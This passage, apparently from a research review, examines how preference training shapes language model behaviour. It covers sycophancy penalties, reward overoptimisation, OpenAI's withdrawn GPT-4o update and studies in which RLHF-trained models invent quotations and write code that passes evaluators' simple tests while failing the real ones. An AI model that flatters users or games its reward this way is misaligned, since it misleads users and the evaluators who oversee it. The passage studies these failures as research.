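An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. This multiplies each endorsing answer's weight by exp(−β · λ), so their average weight becomes exp(−β · λ) · m₁. Endorsement stays at its starting rate when the two groups have equal average weights:

exp(−β · λ) · m₁ = m₀

Solving for the penalty gives

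λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)

If the result is negative, training already reduces endorsement and no penalty is needed. In the worked example, λ = ½ · log(7.39 / 2.72) = 0.5, which cancels the difference in reward and restores the 30% rate.

The penalty lowers the reward for every answer that endorses the user's belief by the same amount, so it doesn't change the model's preferences among endorsing answers or among corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models no more sycophantic than the starting one, the model trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. But the penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a model that endorsed the belief 30% of the time before training still endorses it 30% of the time afterwards.

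Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so a second version uses one penalty for all prompts. This keeps the model from endorsing false beliefs more often on average. Both versions need a classifier that can tell when an answer endorses a false belief. That is difficult when the belief is only implied, and a model trained with the penalty may learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the classifier misses.

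Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a similar result for a reward model that combines scores on separate criteria. The reward model learned from the preferences of a language model following Claude's constitution, which discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted reward still gave sycophancy a positive coefficient. Penalising sycophancy narrowed the gap between the ratings of identical content when users said they liked it and when they said they disliked it. The section on correcting the reward returns to whether such a penalty moves the pressure to another trait.

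### How common the gap is

To find out how often real reward models have a positive gap, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and correct mistakes. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

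On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than corrections. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, and the theory predicts that weak optimisation would reduce sycophancy on those prompts.

The team tested this by running best-of-N with a different language model. As N grew, endorsement became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on those with a negative gap. This is partly expected because the reward model that defined the two groups also selected the answers. Still, the test shows that a gap measured on one model's scripted answers carries over to answers that another model writes without a script. The second model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before, but comparing the two versions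 can't show that a reward gap caused the increase.

The scripted answers are the weakest part of the measurement. An instruction to support the user probably makes the tone warmer and more confident as well as producing agreement. The researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so the reward models may have been scoring the tone. Some prompts also don't clearly involve a false belief. In one, the user asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

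The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the exact optimum, none of which holds in practice. The formulas predict the direction of a change better than its size.

### Do people prefer agreement when it is wrong?

Raters who favour an answer that endorses a mistake may find it kinder, or they may share the mistake. If shared mistakes explain much of this bias, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent annotators, but they didn't test this.

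*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The team, mostly at Meta, used a language model to judge how far answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

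| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Crowdworkers acting as users | Users of a public website | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In most Community Alignment pairs, and about half of those in Chatbot Arena, the two answers were equally agreeable. In pairs without such a tie, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. That is close to the 62% in the worked example, but much of the agreement in these datasets was with users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters don't have a general preference for flattery. They add that a model could still learn to associate agreement with reward from data in which most of the agreement was deserved.

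The large figure for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena, where people rate answers to their own questions, fits the conjecture, but the overall figures don't, because HH-RLHF has the larger gap. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so comparing them can't replace an experiment in which the people who asked the questions and independent annotators rate the same answers.

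The same study shows a small bias growing during reinforcement learning, this time with a language model as the rater. The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge reward sycophancy. They asked another model to write grading instructions for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony still rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores, once with grading instructions that emphasised the value and once with instructions that emphasised its opposite.

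After 10 training steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference was 1.66 points after 500 steps and 2.95 after 1,000, when the value-trained model agreed inappropriately more often in all 20 pairs. The effect is modest, even though these values were chosen to produce it. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

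### When optimisation exploits the reward model's errors

So far this section has assumed that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly. Real reward models also make errors of their own, and strong optimisation produces answers that exploit them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they called the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and scored its answers with the large one.

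The smaller model's score kept climbing, but the gold reward rose at first and then fell. The curves followed simple formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-N: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The constant a determines the early gains, and b determines how quickly they fade. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = a / (2b) and then declines. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so developers could optimise harder before reaching the peak. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early.

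Random errors in the reward model would make the gains smaller than expected, but they wouldn't normally make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses only a large reward model's score as its gold reward, and it acknowledges that the experiment leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what they really want. If the large model had given high scores to answers that endorse false beliefs, more endorsement would have counted as progress.

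*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), notes that over-optimisation can begin before training completes its first pass through the preference data.

However, the true reward need not rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes analyses in which it can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on which answers the reward model gets wrong. If it overrated every answer by the same amount, it would still rank them correctly, and selecting answers by its scores would do no harm.

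Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data supports. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more units of KL. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak reward grew with the data much as predicted, though a large reward model again played the part of the human raters.

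Measured accuracy can fall in the same way. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model trained on an imperfect reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its accuracy on a set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than at the start. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

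### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows what can happen when ratings influence both training and the decision to release. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained on 2 May 2025 that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately.

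OpenAI initially assessed that the changes, including the new thumbs signal, had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". This fits the theory, because when developers add reward signals together, the overall reward gap is the weighted sum of the gaps in each. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores endorsement 0.4 lower than correction and the thumbs signal scores it 0.8 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined gap is −0.16 and training discourages endorsement. With weights of 60% and 40%, it is +0.08 and training encourages it. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights or a test of the update without the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed.

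Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI said it had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that putting a short profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

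OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good before release, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The small number of users who were given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released it based on those results and later called this decision "the wrong call".

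The A/B test used as a release check was poorly suited to detecting the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which largely repeated the training signal. A model that had learned to please users would do well in both training and the test.

OpenAI said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that a version called HH was too sycophantic. HH had won the A/B tests because users came back more often.

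OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that there was a problem with the model's behaviour, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

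OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks and treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early.

Later models did better on the new tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists reduced sycophancy among the model's advances, and *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results. On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from changing the reward.

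## Trustworthiness before and after preference training

OpenAI's account of GPT-4o covers one property of one model, and outsiders can't test the versions from before and after each training step. Li and colleagues tested five properties in models small enough for them to train. They ran the same tests on four models that had only learned to predict text, then again after supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimisation. The models got better at recognising wrong actions but worse on truthfulness, privacy and stereotypes, while toxicity barely changed.

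### The five tests

Three of the models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, came from Pythia, a family built for studying training. The fourth was Meta's Llama-7B. The training data were about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The team first fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained one copy of the result with PPO and another with DPO.

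| Property | Prompts | Score | Average change after PPO or DPO | Where most of it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | About 1,200 sentence openings that tend to draw toxic text | Average over prompts of max(t₁, …, t₅) | Negligible | Slight rise in fine-tuning, slight fall afterwards |
| Stereotype agreement | 1,152 statements (24 groups × 16 topics × 3 wordings) | "Yes" answers ÷ all answers | +150% | Fine-tuning |
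| Missed wrong actions | 983 descriptions of wrong actions | "No" answers ÷ all answers | −31% | Both stages |
| Truthfulness | 817 questions with four or five options | Correct choices ÷ all questions | −25% | Fine-tuning |
| Privacy leakage | 1,800 requests (18 kinds of detail × 100) | Replies that reveal the detail ÷ all replies | +12% | PPO and DPO |

In the toxicity formula, t₁ to t₅ are the detector's scores for five continuations of the same opening.

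The percentage changes are relative to the starting score. For example, the models missed an average of 56.8% of the wrong actions before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. The average fall was about 17 percentage points, or 31% of the starting rate. Stereotype agreement rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8.

These averages come from the version Li and colleagues presented at the 2025 ICLR conference. Their April 2024 preprint gave no overall averages. It covered five Pythia models, the smallest with 70 million parameters, but not Llama. For the preprint's yes-or-no tests, they compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of reading the model's reply.

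Some DPO findings differ between the preprint and the conference version. In the preprint, Li and colleagues reported that DPO cut the 2.8B model's privacy leakage from 82.4% to 16.5% and made most of the models miss more wrong actions. In the conference version, DPO increased leakage and reduced missed wrong actions. Several parts of the set-up changed and it is unclear which one made the difference, so it would be unwise to treat either result as a general effect of DPO.

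Toxicity probably stayed flat because the two training stages had opposite effects. Imitating the preferred answers taught the models some toxic language, since the detector scored 5.7% of those answers above 0.5. Learning from the contrast with the rejected answers, 8.6% of which scored above 0.5, removed some of it. The pattern was the same with harmless sentence openings and with instructions that invited rude replies.

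The drop in truthfulness may come partly from replies that didn't pick an option. The model is told to repeat the correct option, and a reply that repeats none of them scores zero. Before training, between 92% and 100% of replies repeated an option, but Li and colleagues don't give the figure for the trained models. In the preprint, the 2.8B model's accuracy fell from 36.8% to 13.8% after fine-tuning, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. TruthfulQA deliberately includes popular misconceptions, which can also push a model's score below chance.

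### How much of this comes from ratings

Fine-tuning caused most of the change in truthfulness and stereotype agreement. Because fine-tuning doesn't optimise a reward, the covariance formula for optimisation can't account for those changes. Raters still had some influence because they chose the answers the models imitated. But imitating any large set of chat answers might have had the same effect. Fine-tuning a second set of models on the rejected answers would help distinguish these explanations, but the study has no such comparison.

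The increase in privacy leakage is the change most likely to have come from preference optimisation, since most of it appeared after PPO and DPO. Li and colleagues suggest that training on comparisons about helpfulness teaches a model to comply with the latest request. However, the test is an odd measure of privacy. In their example, the system prompt calls phone numbers private, and the user lists four people's numbers and then asks for one of them. A model that answers breaks its instructions but only repeats what the user has already told it.

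The study also didn't measure whether people found the trained models more helpful. They probably did, given what the training was for, but without ratings the study can't show that user ratings diverged from trustworthiness.

Each algorithm ran at only one strength (β = 20 for PPO and 10 for DPO, in the notation of the earlier formulas), so the results can't show whether harder optimisation does more damage. The two largest models also had much lower learning rates than the smallest (one-fiftieth as large in fine-tuning), so differences between model sizes could come from the training settings.

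All four models are tiny and dated by late-2026 standards. Li and colleagues expected larger models to behave similarly because earlier research had found that larger models weren't inherently more trustworthy. That is a weak reason, since the earlier finding is about how trustworthy large models are, not how preference training changes them.

### Saying yes more often

The stereotype and ethics results may both have arisen simply because training made the models say yes more often. Every statement in the stereotype test is a stereotype, so the right answer to "do you agree?" is always no, while every action in the ethics test is wrong, so the right answer to "is this morally wrong?" is always yes. Saying yes more often would therefore raise stereotype agreement and reduce the number of missed wrong actions, which is what happened. Li and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, so this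 explanation is an inference from their test design.

A model that ignores the question and says yes with probability q would agree with a share q of the stereotypes and miss a share 1 − q of the wrong actions. Raising q from 0.43 to 0.61 would produce almost exactly the improvement in ethics that the study found, without improving the model's moral judgement. But it would raise stereotype agreement only to 0.61, and the trained models exceeded 0.8, so something else must have contributed. Perhaps it was the wording, with models saying yes more readily to "do you agree with this statement?" than to "is this action morally wrong?"

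Li and colleagues attribute the rise in stereotype agreement to sycophancy, but that explanation fits the ethics result less well. The ethics scenarios are written in the first person. In one, a student describes squinting at a classmate's exam paper. A sycophantic model should tell such users that they did nothing wrong, and so miss more wrong actions, but the models in the conference version missed fewer.

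The preprint contains evidence for both explanations. After PPO, the largest Pythia model agreed with every stereotype and missed 21% of wrong actions, down from 38%, as expected if it were saying yes more often. After DPO, its stereotype agreement rose from 38% to 80%, but it also missed more wrong actions (54%), which looks more like sycophancy.

The scoring may also exaggerate the changes. The models answered at a temperature close to zero, so they almost always gave the more probable answer. If a model's probability of yes rises from 45% to 55% on a given statement, its recorded answer flips from no to yes. A small shift in probability across many borderline statements can therefore produce a large change in the recorded answers.

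A better test would include harmless actions as well as wrong ones and score the difference between them:

P(yes | wrong action) − P(yes | harmless action)

This score rises only if the model gets better at telling the two kinds of action apart, because a general increase in "yes" answers cancels out.

### Tracing changes to training examples

Li and colleagues also tried to find out which comparisons were responsible. They used influence functions, which estimate how the model's loss on a test example z′ would change if a training example z counted for slightly more:

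I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L is the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the loss fastest, and H describes the curvature of the loss. If the gradients for z and z′ point the same way, learning from z also reduces the loss on z′, so the influence is negative.

H is far too large to compute for a language model, so the team used an approximation called DataInf on a compressed version of the weight changes. For PPO, they traced influence through the reward model instead of the language model. They then reversed the sign of the results, rescaled them to lie between −1 and 1, and averaged them. A positive score means the training examples, on average, pushed the model towards the change the tests found.

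For Pythia-6.9B, stereotype agreement had the highest score of the five properties in fine-tuning (0.064), while privacy leakage had the highest in PPO (0.088) and DPO (0.124). These are the stages at which those results changed most. Truthfulness fits this pattern less well, since fine-tuning caused most of its decline but scored only 0.021. Li and colleagues explain that a low average can mean that a few examples caused most of the change.

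They also picked out comparisons that looked harmful and checked their scores. In one, about whether blonde people are dumb, an answer calls some stereotypes "well-founded". The scores mostly agreed with the researchers' intuitions. The theory behind influence functions assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so the scores are rough estimates. The team didn't test them by removing the highest-scoring comparisons and retraining the model to see whether it does better, though they propose this as a use for the method.

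### Are better models more trustworthy?

Earlier comparisons between finished models were more reassuring. The survey *Trustworthy LLMs* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that models with more alignment training generally scored better on overall trustworthiness, although the benefit varied by category. *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets, found that trustworthiness and general capability tended to rise together.

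These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. Finished models differ in size, data and safety training as well as in how much their developers optimised for ratings. Suppose a strong model falls from 80% to 75% on a truthfulness test during preference training, and a weak model scores 50%. The strong model is still much more truthful, and a comparison of finished models would not show its five-point drop. Users can choose between models by comparing the finished versions, but a developer needs to compare the same model before and after a training step to learn what that step did.

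### Newer and larger models

In recent studies, preference training doesn't change all trustworthiness properties in the same direction. Even for a single property, the direction can depend on how the test question is posed.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked stereotypes in OLMo 2, an open family of models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. It compared the probabilities a model gave to pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as one calling Italy full of lazy people and one calling it full of diligent people. The preference for stereotypes appeared early in pretraining, within about the first 7% for the smallest model. It then stayed roughly level through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker decides whether an answer is correct.

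Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, also found that stereotyping stayed fairly stable across the training stages of the 8B version of Apertus, a Swiss open model. The test used there describes two people without indicating which of them is to blame for something, and asks both a negative and a positive question about them. Neither test gives a model a worse score for saying yes more often. Their flat results are what one would expect if much of the rise in Li and colleagues' study came from models saying yes more often, though the studies also used different models and training data.

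Training that uses no ratings can also change trustworthiness scores a lot. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared chat models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with versions trained to reason step by step. Developers had trained these versions to imitate worked solutions (fine-tuning), rewarded them for good reasoning (reinforcement learning), or trained them on a stronger model's reasoning (distillation). The table gives average results in per cent under ordinary instructions.

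| | Chat model | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Accuracy on ethics questions | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Refused ethics questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |

After fine-tuning, the models refused to answer most of the moral judgement questions, so their lower scores don't show that their judgement got worse. When the prompt included examples of refusing to share personal details, the chat models still leaked them 22% of the time. This rate rose to 83% after fine-tuning and fell to 5% after distillation. None of this training aimed at helpfulness ratings, so a drop in trustworthiness after RLHF isn't enough to show that the ratings caused it, since any further training can disturb behaviour it doesn't target.

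Further training after fine-tuning could also worsen or improve privacy in Apertus. Otroshi Shahreza gave the model invented records for three people, with strict instructions to share each person's data only with that person. One user then asked for someone else's details directly, or offered a wrong number and asked the model to correct it. When asked for a correction, the 8B model disclosed the data in 71% of cases after fine-tuning, 82% after RLVR and 97% after DPO. The 70B model's rate rose from 84% to 96% after RLVR. When the user asked directly, however, the 70B model's disclosure rate fell from 32% to 4% after DPO.

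Much of the increase came from RLVR, which involves no judgement of helpfulness. The last rise is closer to the effect of optimising ratings, because a language model ranked replies by helpfulness for the 8B model's DPO stage. The 70B model's first round of DPO also used scores for truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, which may be why it got better at obeying the confidentiality rule when the request was blunt.

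Calibration looks worse after post-training, which comprises all the steps that turn a text predictor into a chat model. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their chat versions on more than 22,000 factual questions. In every pair, the chat version made more errors to which it assigned a probability of at least 95%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 to 0.10 for the original models and 0.26 to 0.40 for the chat versions. Part of this came from the chat format, but the increase in confident errors persisted when both versions received the same plain prompts.

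The evidence on factual accuracy is more mixed. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning increased both correct answers and hallucinations, because the models learned to answer instead of abstaining. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that reasoning models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning became more accurate on factual questions, while most of those trained with reinforcement learning alone became less accurate. One of the latter, MiMo-7B, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.

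DPO had its largest effect in a study of whether models summarise documents faithfully. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their main claim, which matched the model's beliefs in one and contradicted them in the other. After fine-tuning, the 70B version of Tülu 3, another open model, was 4.2 percentage points less faithful to the documents that contradicted its beliefs than to those that matched them. After DPO, the gap was 31.2 points. On safety-related topics, the share of summaries that reversed the claim without telling the reader rose from 6% to 47%.

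This change could improve a truthfulness score, because a model that reverses a false health claim makes a true statement while misreporting the document. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that safety training taught models to avoid repeating harmful claims. But when they trained a model without the safety data, DPO still added 11.5 points to the 8.7 from fine-tuning.

Sycophancy has the broadest evidence. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined 741 saved model versions from 30 training histories. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then measured how much more often the model changed that verdict when the user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark. They tried both verdicts and both orders of the options, so a general preference for one word couldn't produce the result.

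Most models already gave in to users before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra rate of changed verdicts rose from 24 to 59 percentage points partway through pretraining, when instruction-style data was added. Post-training then lowered it in the standard chat version and raised it in the reasoning version. Across 29 training histories, the rate typically changed by 11 points, in either direction, between the original model and the finished one.

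Preference training had a clearer effect on which questions a model gave in on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for the 8B version of Tülu 3 from earlier versions, after accounting for answers that changed without any pressure. Predictions from the model's own DPO version removed 85% of the remaining error, while predictions from a different model trained from the same starting point removed only 19%. Two models with the same average sycophancy can therefore fail on quite different questions, and a training stage that leaves the average unchanged may still change which questions the model is unreliable on.

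## Comparing approval with correctness

To find out whether people would notice a model's mistakes, researchers ask them to judge answers already known to be right or wrong. The tests in the last section can't show this.

### Four measures

Wen and colleagues reported four figures for each model:

- Correctness: the share of answers that are right.
- Approval: the share of answers that raters judge to be right.
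- Evaluation error rate: the share of answers that raters misjudge, in either direction.
- False positive rate: among wrong answers, the share that raters judge to be right.

The approval-correctness gap is approval minus correctness. Let F be the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, and M the share that are right but rejected. Then

approval − correctness = F − M

evaluation error rate = F + M

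false positive rate = F / (1 − correctness)

Wrong answers that raters approve (F) and right answers that they reject (M) can cancel out in the gap between approval rate and accuracy. In the earlier example, raters approved 20 of 30 wrong answers and rejected 20 of 70 right ones. The gap is zero, but the raters' error rate is 40% and their false positive rate is 67%.

The paper's printed formulas for the error rate and the false positive rate compare the truth with the training reward. The reward must be a mistake for the human judgement, since the definitions in words and the results both concern human evaluators.

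A false positive rate can rise after training even if no wrong answer has become more convincing. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong, 40 easy and 60 hard, and raters approve 20% of the wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of those to hard ones. The false positive rate is 44%. If training corrects 30 of the easy answers and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 54%, because more of the remaining errors are on hard questions, where mistakes are harder to spot.

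Wen and colleagues avoided this by calculating the rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the example, that leaves the same 70 questions, and the rate is 54% both times. However, the figure leaves out any mistakes that training introduced.

### Before and after training

The experiment used two tasks, reading comprehension and programming. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming problems came from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

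Wen and colleagues fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters, one for each task, and then trained them with PPO. They used three rewards:

- General reward (reading): a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.
- Task-specific reward (reading): a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions.
- Programming reward: a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

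The programming reward imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

The final evaluators were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The team had hired more, but dropped those who were careless or inaccurate in a trial round. For each dataset, evaluators judged both models' answers to 250 questions without knowing which model had written them. Readers had three minutes and could see the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators rated their confidence that the answer was right as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more money for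 correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues write that correctness barely increased. But *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how training can tip a model from one behaviour into another, interprets their result for the general reward as a fall of 1.8 points. If so, the gap between approval and correctness widened by 11.2 points.

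The formulas above show which mistakes became more common. In programming, approval and the error rate both rose by about 14 points. If correctness stayed level, nearly all of the extra errors were wrong programs that evaluators approved. Under the task-specific reward, the error rate rose by 15.6 points but approval by only 6.0, so about 11 points of the increase came from approving wrong answers and 5 from rejecting right ones. These readers' final error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

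Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators under the task-specific reward, 76% under the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators couldn't account for the result. Reduced effort couldn't explain it either, because readers used their full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

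The false positive rates are less precise than their decimal places imply. Both models were wrong on only about 100 of the 250 questions in each comparison, because the team sampled equal numbers of questions that both got right and questions that both got wrong. It reweighted the other measures to reflect the usual mix of right and wrong answers.

### How wrong answers became convincing

Evaluators explained their verdicts, so Wen and colleagues could see what had changed. On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the untrained model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with made-up quotations full of research findings and sums of money, and the evaluator agreed, citing the statistics.

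The untrained model also tended to contradict itself, for example by defending one option and then arguing for the other. After training, the model stuck to its choice, and its remaining logical errors were subtler. It also got better at picking real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could fool even an evaluator who looked them up.

In programming, the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, even when they were worse programs. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's passed the evaluator's tests.

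The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own simple tests, the kind that training had rewarded the model for passing. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Misplaced confidence also grew. Readers more often marked wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. Programmers more often did so with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew that the problems were hard and that a program could have a hidden bug.

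As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased far less than in the main experiment. Rewarding correctness did not improve the models' arguments on the reading task, so evaluators often said they were unsure. The researchers conclude that flaws in the other rewards had taught the models to exploit people's weaknesses.

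### The critique

Those flaws may have been much worse than in ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the experiment but ended up questioning it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. When they reran the reading task with the general reward, the reward rose and accuracy fell somewhat, as in the original. But their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The fine-tuned model that the original team released already chose B in 88.5% of cases, before PPO.

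This may be because the training code cut passages to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o answered no for about 86 to 88% of questions, so a model given only the shortened passage would mostly have to guess.

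The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage, so it couldn't check quotations or determine whether the chosen option was right. It could still reward arguments that sounded good. Training therefore gave the model a strong incentive to become more persuasive but little chance to become more accurate.

Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions these restrictions. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it lists the language model's inputs the same way, even though that model saw part of the passage, so few readers would have learned of the problem from the table.

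They then fixed the set-up for the general reward. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full story, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, because Llama 2 can't process texts that long. They also had the model reason before choosing an option, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% before training to 72% afterwards, and the reward also rose. In the original set-up, accuracy was about 52% before training and about 50% afterwards.

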